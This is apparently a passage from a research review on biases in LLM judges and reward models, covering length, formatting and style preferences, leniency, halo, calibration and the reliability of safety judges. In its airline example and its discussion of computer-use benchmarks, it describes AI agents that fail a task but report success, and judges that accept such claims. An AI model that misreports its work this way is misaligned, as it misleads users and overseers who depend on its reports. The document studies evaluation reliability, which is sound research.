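They conclude that length control moves the judge away from human preferences, since the length-controlled figures differ from the human ones by 7 to 24 points. But length control estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long, and people comparing answers of different lengths aren't judging that. Human choices against a baseline of matched length are a fairer standard, and the length-controlled figures differ from those by only 2 to 10 points. Matching the baseline's length is still more accurate than length control, with errors of about one point.

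The judge was also no more sensitive to length than the people were. Between the concise and detailed instructions, the win rate rose by 51 points when people picked the winners and by 50 when the judge did. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found something similar with nine judges and 5,364 answers that trained annotators had also scored. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the annotators' scores. Either the longer answers were better, or the annotators and the judges overvalued length equally.

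Gains from preference training can also persist when answers are compared at equal length. DPO made TÜLU 2 70B's answers about 45% longer and raised its win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline. Against a length-matched baseline, the gain was 7.0 points, about five sixths as large. The 7B version kept about two thirds of its gain. These shares are much larger than the 2% on WebGPT, but that figure is for rewards rather than win rates and comes from a different model and training method.

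### What reward models respond to

Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. For the eight forum answers whose RATE estimates averaged 0.002, comparing the longer answers with the shorter ones gives a difference of 0.014. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap between the two figures is in the same direction as in their full tests.

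By contrast, all ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones. FsfairX, for example, gave them average scores of 2.68, 1.83 and −1.40. Reber and colleagues also tested FsfairX. The two sets of results are compatible if reward models respond mainly to content. Answering a question again in more detail can add new points, while RATE's rewriter was told to change only the length.

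But more information doesn't always make an answer better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

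To measure this tendency, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time when the annotators preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. This gap of 59 points fell to 44.6 when the two answers were about equally long. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the gap at about equal length ranged from 26 to 45.5 points. Controlling for length therefore leaves a large bias towards specific but false details, and this bias concerns substance rather than style.

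The judges did better when they first corrected the errors in both answers, merged the results into one reference answer, and compared the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement on the difficult pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, and the gap between longer and shorter preferred answers shrank from 32.9 to 20.3 points.

### Evaluators that penalise length

Developers who try to remove length bias can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). The paper measures how often each reward model scores each correct answer above the wrong one.

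The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but chose it at a high rate when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. The test would be more complete with wordy wrong answers, which a model biased towards length should also favour. To reduce the bias, the researchers found the direction in each model's activations that separates wordy from concise correct answers and removed it. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the two without making the models less accurate on answers of ordinary length.

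Translation metrics can penalize more content while still favoring more words. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics that score a translation without a reference translation. The researchers joined up to five consecutive segments of error-free translation and scored the growing passage. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments in every language pair, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. The researchers traced the penalty in one metric, MetricX-24, to its training data, which had few long, error-free translations.

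They also compared 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equally good. MetricX-24 chose the shorter version slightly more often, 56.4% of the time for translations from English and 51.9% for translations into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only 40.6% and 42.2% of the time, although a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had marked down the longer passages in the first experiment. A single figure for "length bias" would hide this difference.

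### Whether register explains the rest

Biber's informational dimension measures grammar, not the amount of advice, so it isn't a good measure of what makes long answers attractive. Pasting an answer three times changes its score very little. Text dense with nouns can also make few claims. For example, "The initial treatment of the stain is the application of a cloth" is full of nouns but means little more than "blot it". An answer's length, number of claims and register can therefore vary separately.

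Register could still explain part of a preference for length if longer answers tend to differ in register from shorter ones. The padded answer about wine has a compliment and a "you", so it is more involved than the short one. If it wins, voters may like its friendliness rather than its length. A model that pads its answers with formal phrases would make them less involved.

An experiment could separate these effects by writing a short and a long version of each answer in both an involved and an informational register, with the same claims in all four. The long versions should be at least 400 words so that their register scores are reasonably stable, and the short ones perhaps half that, with several answers pooled to check their register. Register explains the apparent preference for length if long versions win only when they are also more involved, but not if they win equally often in both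 registers.

Votes on ordinary answers could provide a second test. The regressions suggested earlier for Biber's features would need one more step, adding the number of true and relevant claims before the register dimensions. If the length coefficient fell to about zero when the claims were added, that would mean voters were rewarding content, and register would have little of the length effect left to explain. Register would be the better explanation if the coefficient fell only after the dimensions were added. None of these studies makes that comparison. It may be more informative for ordinary voters than for judges, because the result from Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggests that judges may show little preference for length beyond that of trained annotators.

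## Separating a judge's taste in style from its leniency

A judge that weighs length much as people do can still make other errors. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight to Friday. The agent fails to change the booking but sends a neat summary saying she now flies on Friday. A judge scoring this reply could make any of four errors.

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
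|---|---|---|
| Taste in style | prefers a bulleted reply to the same reply in prose | restyle the reply and compare the scores |
| Severity or leniency | scores every reply a point lower or higher than people do | compare the judge's average score with people's |
| Halo | gives a clear reply a high mark for accuracy too | collect separate marks and check whether they move together too closely |
| Accepting failed work | passes the reply although the booking hasn't changed | count the failures it accepts and the successes it rejects |

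Several of these errors can lead to the same verdict. A judge might pass the airline's reply because it favors neat summaries, because it passes almost everything, or because it accepts the claim about Friday without checking the booking. Reformatting the reply would fix only the first error.

### A model of a judge's score

A simple rating model keeps taste and severity apart:

score = *q* + *c* + (*b* + *d*)*x* + *e*

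Here *q* is the answer's quality, and *c* is the judge's offset, which is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a severe one. The style term *x* is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one. *b* is judges' average taste for formatting, and *d* is how far this judge's taste differs from that average (the judge-by-style interaction). *e* is everything else, including the judge's mistakes about quality.

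Suppose answer A is plain with a quality of 7, and answer B is formatted with a quality of 6.5. Let *b* be 0.5 and *e* be 0.

| Judge | Offset *c* | Interaction *d* | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A by 0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | B by 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | B by 0.5 |

Judges 2 and 3 are three points apart in severity but choose the same winner by the same margin. The offset is in both of a judge's scores, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

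B's lead = (*q*B − *q*A) + (*b* + *d*)(*x*B − *x*A)

Judges 1 and 3 are equally severe but choose different winners. Only answer B is formatted, so a judge's taste in formatting changes B's score but not A's. If both answers had the same formatting, taste would cancel out of the comparison, as severity does.

Severity matters more when a judge has to pass or fail each answer. With a pass mark of 6, judge 2 passes both answers, and judges 1 and 3 fail both. Severity also doesn't cancel out when different judges score the two answers. If judge 1 scored A and judge 2 scored B, B would lead by 3.5 points.

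Halo can let a judge's taste in style affect marks that shouldn't depend on style. To include halo, the model needs a separate mark for each criterion, such as clarity and accuracy, and it adds a fraction of the judge's overall impression to each mark. If formatting raises that impression by one point and the fraction is 0.3, the mark for accuracy rises by 0.3 even though the facts are the same.

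Real judges differ by more than a constant. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.68 and Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 5.99. Qwen gave both Gemini and itself an average of 8.02. If the two judges differed only by a constant, the gap between the two models' scores would be the same for both judges. Taste in style may explain part of the difference, but so may a judge's preference for its own answers or a weak judge's failure to notice mistakes.

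### What judges prefer when the content is the same

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the taste of five judges directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in markdown and in plain prose, with the same content in both. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie. Soumik then calculated

bias = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

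A bias of 0.76, for example, could mean that a judge chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% of the time.

| Judge | Bias, all topics | Bias, maths | Bias, creative writing | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
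| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

The last column comes from a comparison with two human annotators, one of them Soumik, who chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts on the same 30 pairs. Four of the five judges chose it much more often. But the human sample is tiny. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only about half the pairs. Soumik puts the uncertainty at 13 percentage points either way, but this is calculated as if all 60 verdicts were independent and doesn't account for how much other readers might have differed. The judges' figures for these pairs may also be too high. Llama chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, a bias of 0.70, compared with 0.40 over all 50 pairs in both orders.

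The evidence of an excess taste for markdown is fairly strong for the Gemini models and weaker for Llama, and GPT-4o shows no such taste. But most of the judges favoured markdown much more in maths than in creative writing, so part of their preference may reflect how useful formatting is for the task. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different tastes.

Position mattered far less than style. When both answers were identical, no judge favoured the first or second by more than 0.04, but that test is easy because a judge can call a tie. Soumik also ran the judges on 400 pairs of real answers in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 3% to 14%, so the order or random variation still changed about a tenth of its verdicts. Weaker judges can show much more position bias when the difference is hard to see. In *ChartJudgeBench*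 (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models chose between two charts, one with a single added flaw, and DeepSeek-VL picked the first chart 99.9% of the time.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* covers styles other than markdown. A model rewrote 600 research ideas in 15 ways, including wordy, grand and overconfident versions. Four general-purpose judges scored the restyled ideas an average of 0.57 points away from neutral paraphrases. This measure ignores the direction of the difference, so it can't show which styles the judges liked. Random variation in a judge's scores would also raise it, even if the judge had no preference between styles.

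Style changed the scores for clarity most, by 1.19 points, followed by feasibility, by 0.70. Clarity should depend partly on the writing, but feasibility shouldn't, so the change in feasibility scores may be a halo effect from the presentation. Restyling also changed which ideas ranked highest, replacing 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Some of these changes may come from rewrites that altered the substance. Two annotators found that about 93% of the rewrites they sampled kept the scientific substance, but the share was only 87.5% for rewrites that combined grand, novel and practical framing.

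### Severity that correlations can't detect

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated language models like human examiners and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting scores. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points.

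Correlation with human scores doesn't measure a judge's leniency, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick were both at 0.53, but Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower. Correlation alone gives no reason to prefer either judge, even though many students would pass with one and fail with the other.

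Human examiners can agree much better than this. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays from four sets, each essay scored by two trained raters. The two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A spread among 11 judges will naturally be larger than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' offsets was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

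The offset can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because some essays are in the top fifth only because a human marker was generous, and a second marker would tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

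Style has more influence when a judge compresses differences in quality. In the earlier example, A is better than B by 0.5 points in quality. If the judge's taste for formatting adds 0.4 points to B's score, A still wins. But if the judge also halves all differences in quality, A's advantage shrinks to 0.25 points and B wins, although the judge's taste is the same.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's marks for different criteria after the rating model had accounted for the essay and the judge. The planned analysis suggested that judges had more halo than trained raters, but it compared judges on Portuguese essays with raters on English ones. When both marked the same English essays on the same criteria, the judges had less halo. Their median correlation was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the trained raters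 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Judges do show halo, but there is no good evidence that they show more of it than trained raters.

Accuracy can hide leniency, just as correlation hides severity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to very hard questions as right or wrong, with the correct answers provided. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across designs. The paper defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. On 124 answers where nearly all the designs agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

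These percentages are based on few errors, only about 21 in 600 verdicts for an average judge. They also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 400 of the 600 answers are wrong, it will accept 20 wrong answers and reject 10 right ones, so its leniency will be 67% even though it treats both kinds equally. The designs can be compared fairly because they all judged the same answers, but a figure above 50% doesn't by itself show that a judge is lenient. The labels are also partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the designs' own verdict wherever at least 90% of them agreed.

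### The same judge on different tasks

It would be convenient if each judge had one level of leniency that researchers could measure once and subtract everywhere. Several results suggest otherwise.

| Judge | Lenient | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | chart editing: accepted 91% of good charts and 30% of bad ones | chart reproduction: accepted 65% of good charts and 16% of bad ones |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | computer use: accepted 98% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones | Portuguese essays: 19% of the scale below people |
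| Llama 3.3 70B | Portuguese essays: 3% of the scale above people | English essays: 19% of the scale below people |

The first row, from Wu and colleagues, is the cleanest comparison because the two tasks are similar and have about equal numbers of good and bad charts. The essay figures come from Sunkavalli. The computer-use figures come from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone.

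Part of each change may come from the human graders' standards. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. A judge with a fixed standard would look severe compared with the Egyptian graders and lenient compared with the Iraqi ones. Each answer had only one human grader, so one person's habits could also affect the result.

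Abdoli and colleagues subtracted the human score from the judge's and averaged the differences. On average, GPT-5.4 scored answers 1.12 percentage points lower than the human graders did, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 6.10 points higher. The design tends to make judges look lenient, because the human graders listed the errors they had found in each answer and the judges only had to say whether each one was present. A judge could miss errors but couldn't add new ones. Large differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Grok 4.3 scored only 2.01 points higher than the human graders on average, but its typical distance from the human score was 13 points, the largest of the five judges.

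A judge's leniency also depends on the wording of its instructions and on its software version. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guide, the order of the judges from most to least severe stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment on rating toxic sentences, changing only the numerical scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points out of a range of six points.

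### Whether style explains leniency

The best case for a link comes from judges of computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs whose outcomes people had checked. By default, a judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions at each step. Judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Because 57% of the runs were failures, the ratio would have been only about 1.3 to 1 if judges had been equally likely to misjudge a failed run and a successful one. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task.

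Sun and colleagues think judges rely on the agent's narrative, so a confident closing claim can mislead them. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% and showing different screenshots changed 5% to 7%.

This shows that judges depend on the text, but it doesn't show that they respond to its style. The text contains evidence, such as what the agent typed into a form, and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without it. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Much of the text's influence therefore comes from the record of what the agent did. A closing sentence such as "The flight is now on Friday" is also a factual claim, and if it is false, a judge that accepts it has made a mistake about substance.

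In the tests of substance on research ideas, direct judges ranked the better of two ideas higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as failures. When the better idea was written plainly and the weaker one persuasively, they succeeded 55.4% of the time. If persuasive style were the main reason that judges overrate weak work, the second figure should be clearly lower. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different pairs, but it suggests that judges often miss weak substance even when style does little to hide it.

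*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that people had highlighted in 120 web documents with those that 18 models ranked as most important. On a typical document, with 14 sentences picked by each model or reader, two models had 8.7 in common and two readers had 4.1. To test whether the models preferred a different register, such as encyclopedic prose, the researchers compared sentences that only models chose with sentences that only readers chose on 11 surface features, including definitional verbs, capitalised words and the first person. They found no evidence of such a preference, which also counts against a simple stylistic explanation.

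The models and readers chose different sentences, but the surface style of those sentences was much the same. The models initially seemed to prefer a certain register, but the sentences they chose were also about 20 characters longer than the readers' choices and came earlier in the document. Longer sentences have more room for most of these style features. Among sentences matched for length and position, none of the 11 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

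This evidence is indirect because the study involved choosing sentences to highlight, not grading them pass or fail. Its eleven surface features also cover much less than Biber's 67. The study does show how easily length can make a difference in content look like a taste for a register. A taste for polished writing probably explains less of judges' leniency than their tendency to accept claims they haven't checked, but nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

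A direct test could start with computer-use runs whose outcomes are known, and rewrite only the agent's closing report. Each run would need four versions:

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claims success | version 1 | version 2 |
| Lists the last actions without claiming success | version 3 | version 4 |

The screenshots and the record of actions would stay the same. Comparing the columns would measure the effect of style, and comparing the rows would measure the effect of the claim. The test should also include successful runs. If polish raises the odds of acceptance equally for successes and failures, it makes the judge more lenient in general. If it raises them only for failures, it hides mistakes. If style explains why some judges are more lenient than others, the gaps between judges should shrink when all of them read plain reports.

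Each judge should also read one version twice, to show how many verdicts change by chance. If plain wording makes a judge accept failed runs five percentage points less often, and 12% of verdicts change in one direction or the other, about 375 failed runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The benchmark by Sun and colleagues has 579 failed runs.

### Comparing the remedies

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, telling judges to watch out for style barely changed its average effect on scores, which was 0.58 points with the prompt and 0.57 without it. When judges were given warnings from a small model trained to detect an idea's style, they preferred a strong idea written plainly to a weak one written persuasively 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%. The effect of style on scores fell only to 0.50, so the detector mostly helped judges to recognise substance. When the warnings came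 from a general-purpose model instead, the effect rose to 1.00, perhaps because the judges over-corrected.

Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also tried a longer prompt that added a scoring guide to the step-by-step reasoning, and ran it with the answers in both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but also raised its bias towards markdown slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less biased towards a style.

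Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging. This cancels any taste for formatting but leaves differences in tone and wording.

A longer prompt can make a judge less lenient without much change in its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that 81.3% of judges' errors were lenient with a minimal prompt, compared with 52.4% with a long one. At 21 errors per judge, wrongly accepted answers fell from about 17 to 11, while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 4 to 10. The long prompt included worked examples, detailed rules and a step-by-step procedure, and it is unclear which of these made the judges stricter. Lower reasoning effort made no clear difference to accuracy or leniency.

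Using several judges can offset the quirks of each one. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of allocating five judge calls per question and checked how often each way ranked a different model first than the full panel of five did.

| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| one judge scores everything | 51% |
| a random judge for each answer | 33% |
| all five judges score one answer | 27% |
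| judges take turns, one answer each | 20% |

Taking turns works best because every judge contributes equally and the model produces five answers instead of one. It also averages out some interactions. Zhu and colleagues estimate a separate offset for each pair of judge and model, so each offset includes any extra leniency towards that model's style.

Taking turns can't remove a taste that the whole panel shares. The three invented judges from earlier would give B an average lead of 0.17, although A is the better answer. The experiment can't detect such a bias because it uses the panel's own ranking as the standard. Shared tastes are plausible because models agree with each other much more than readers do about which sentences matter. Shared mistakes also limit how much voting helps. In the computer-use benchmark, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point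 more accurate than the best judge alone.

Calibration uses a sample of human scores to correct a judge. The table shows Sunkavalli's results with 100 human-scored essays. The first column of figures gives the average across the judges, and the others cover one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, at a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Typical error, points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
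| none | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| subtract the average offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| also adjust the spread of scores | 154 | 10% | 16% |

Calibrating with ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error to 167 points. Using more helps little because most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays. Even after calibration, Nova Lite gave the wrong result for about a quarter of all essays. Developers also need to recalibrate when a judge changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions reliably detected four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Asking for each mark in a separate call reduced halo the most, roughly halving it in the cheaper judges.

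Subtracting an offset can't correct a judge's taste in style, because it shifts every score equally. Correcting for taste requires a calibration sample that contains both styles, a separate term for style, and more human scores. With a typical error of 160 points, 100 essays determine a judge's offset to within about 16 points (one standard error). The same 100 essays, split evenly between two styles, determine how differently the judge treats them only to within about 32 points, so equal precision would take 400 essays. Scoring restyled copies of the same essays would measure the judge's taste more cheaply, but only human scores for both versions can show how much of that taste people share.

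## Correcting alignment evaluations for style

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with an attack or by telling users when they are wrong. Language models judge many of these tests, so a judge's bias towards certain styles can distort the results. A model that apologises at length when it refuses might be rated safer than one that refuses in five words. Correcting for style is worthwhile only if it makes the evaluation measure the behaviour more accurately.

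### What counts as a sharper evaluation

Four changes would suggest that a correction had made an evaluation sharper:

- The verdicts agree more often with a standard based on content, such as experts' labels of whether a response gives dangerous instructions.
- Fewer verdicts change when someone restyles the responses.
- Different judges agree with each other more often.
- The scores better predict how the models behave elsewhere, such as in longer conversations.

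To count as an improvement, a style correction has to bring the scores closer to expert labels or to the models' behaviour in other settings. A smaller style coefficient, resistance to restyling and agreement between judges are not enough, even together, because two judges that passed every response would do well on all three. In the French votes, controlling for style changed many models' ranks without bringing the ranking closer to most benchmarks.

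### A procedure for correcting style

1. Fix the construct, which is the behaviour the evaluation should measure, precisely enough for two experts to apply it in the same way.
2. List the styles that belong to the construct and leave them in the score.
3. Restyle a sample of responses in the remaining styles, keeping the content the same.
4. Measure the flip rate, and compare it with the rate for rewrites that keep the original style.
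5. Adjust the scores for the average effect of style.
6. Compare the raw and adjusted results with expert labels.
7. Publish the raw and adjusted scores together.

Suppose two models respond to the same 1,000 dangerous requests, and a judge passes 80% of model A's responses and 90% of model B's. Model A refuses curtly, while model B refuses warmly and apologises. The researchers decide that a response passes if it withholds the dangerous information and clearly refuses. Clarity is part of what they want to measure, so every rewrite has to keep an explicit refusal. Warmth isn't, though it would be in an evaluation of how well models support people in a crisis.

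The researchers sample 200 responses from each model and make a curt and a warm version of each. The judge reads both versions.

| Model | Curt version passes | Warm version passes | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88% | 24 of 200 |
| B | 82% | 90% | 24 of 200 |

The flip rate is 12%, compared with 4% for rewrites that keep the original style. For each model, 20 of the 24 changed verdicts favour the warm version and four the curt one, so warmth raises the pass rate by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. If 12 had favoured each version, the flip rate would be the same, but warmth would not change either model's pass rate.

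B's raw lead is 10 points. Subtracting the 8 points due to warmth leaves a lead of 2, with a standard error of about 2, so the models may be equally good at refusing.

Experts then label the sampled responses by their content and pass 82% of A's and 83% of B's, which supports the adjusted result. If they had passed 81% of A's and 91% of B's, the adjustment would have been an over-correction. The judge agrees with the experts on 84% of B's responses in the warm version and 90% in the curt version, so its individual verdicts have also become more accurate.

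The researchers would publish both leads, both flip rates and the expert labels. They would still need a second judge to check whether agreement had improved, and a different test, perhaps with longer conversations, to check whether the adjusted scores predict behaviour elsewhere.

### How far safety judges agree

Choosing a construct that judges can apply consistently may matter more than adjusting for style. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested models with multilingual versions of harmful requests. Two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, gave each response two labels. One was for refusal, and the other was for unsafe compliance, which means giving content that would help someone to carry out the request. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

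κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a pilot with responses from Gemini and DeepSeek models, kappa for refusal was about 0.95 for both. For unsafe compliance, it was only 0.47 for Gemini and 0.21 for DeepSeek.

Agreement was higher in the main experiment, where kappa for unsafe compliance was about 0.88 for both models. Kappa can be very low when the behaviour is rare, even when judges usually agree. Among 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4 mini, one judge marked five as unsafe and the other marked 19, with only one in common. The two judges gave the same label 99.2% of the time, but kappa was 0.08. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unsafe responses were too rare in the DeepSeek pilot for kappa to be stable.

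Much of the disagreement in the pilot looks like a difference in how strict the judges are, which restyling can't remove. Haiku marked 152 of Gemini's responses as unsafe. Qwen marked 147 of those and another 266.

People could apply the definition of unsafe compliance consistently. Two annotators labelled 185 responses from the main experiment and agreed on 182 of the 183 for which both gave a definite answer. The two judges matched the final human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 of the 185 responses, and on unsafe compliance for 178 and 177. Refusal is therefore somewhat easier to judge, but it is not the same as safety, because a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful to an attacker.

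The wording of a judge's instructions can change the results far more than this. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to assess six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Some versions differed in more than wording, since they asked the judge to assess each claim separately or to act as an expert. But even versions with the same structure and the same kind of role produced differences of up to 20.1 points.

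DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every version, but some models with similar rates changed order. The effect also varied between models, and GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the share of responses judged harmful changed by 39.6 points, compared with less than 6 in every other category. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful depends on what the evaluation is for, so defining harm more exactly might remove much of the variation. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

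Earlier research that Zhang reviews also shows that restyling responses is enough to change some safety verdicts. Evaluators should therefore repeat the restyling test with several versions of the judge's instructions. In the invented comparison, the 8-point effect of warmth would be hard to trust if it disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions.

Judges agree less on whether a refusal is good than on whether a response is a refusal. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) studied refusals to people who may be in crisis or planning violence. Two annotators and a judge model, Qwen 3.5 397B, rated the same 50 responses. The annotators agreed well on whether a response refused (κ = 0.85) and whether it pointed to outside help (0.89). They agreed much less on whether it used a sound psychological strategy (0.20) or suited the user's situation (0.29). The last two ratings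 used a five-point scale, and kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement, so the figures exaggerate the gap.

One annotator gave very low marks for psychological strategy to some short refusals that contained little more than a safety statement and a list of resources, but the judge rated them highly. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the judge scored more leniently when a short question gave the model little to respond to, while the annotators applied a more general standard. Lengthening these refusals to remove a supposed bias would be a mistake, because the annotator and the judge disagree about what a good refusal should contain.

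### When a moral register looks like a moral doctrine

Register analysis can also prevent researchers from mistaking a change of style for a change of values. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve the moral judgment of a small model, Gemma 4 4B, by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. In each dilemma, two duties conflicted, and a logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both as encoded.

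The model argued each dilemma from five ethical positions: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. For each position, it wrote eight arguments and then judged every pair in both orders. An argument won a comparison only if the model chose it both times. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to write the kinds of argument that won.

The researchers counted 101 features in the arguments, including many of Biber's, and compared the model's first and second passes through the dilemmas. "Must" and "should" increased most, by 1.01 standard deviations. Adjusting for answer length reduced this increase to 0.26 standard deviations. "Because" and "though" became less common, while words like "thus" became more common. Sentences became shorter and had fewer subordinate clauses. In an invented example, "keeping the promise may matter more,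 because she relied on it" would become "you must keep the promise".

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the shift in the model's writing after training is "a register, not an ethical doctrine". The model used "must" and "should" more often, which a reader could easily mistake for a turn to Kant's ethics of duties that hold whatever the consequences. But the two words increased under all five positions, by 24% in Kantian arguments and by 34% to 49% in the others, and 86% of the features changed in the same direction under every position. Specifically Kantian words became less common in the Kantian arguments, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words.

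The prompts always told the model which position to argue, so the experiment can't show which position the model would choose. It does show that a more prescriptive style is poor evidence that the model has adopted a new doctrine. The style probably came from the reward, since the use of "must" and "should" was more strongly associated with winning than any other feature. Among the features that changed consistently and were clearly associated with the reward, 82% moved in the rewarded direction.

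The model's new writing style could also look like better judgment. The table compares the model before and after training, using moral questions that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
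| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

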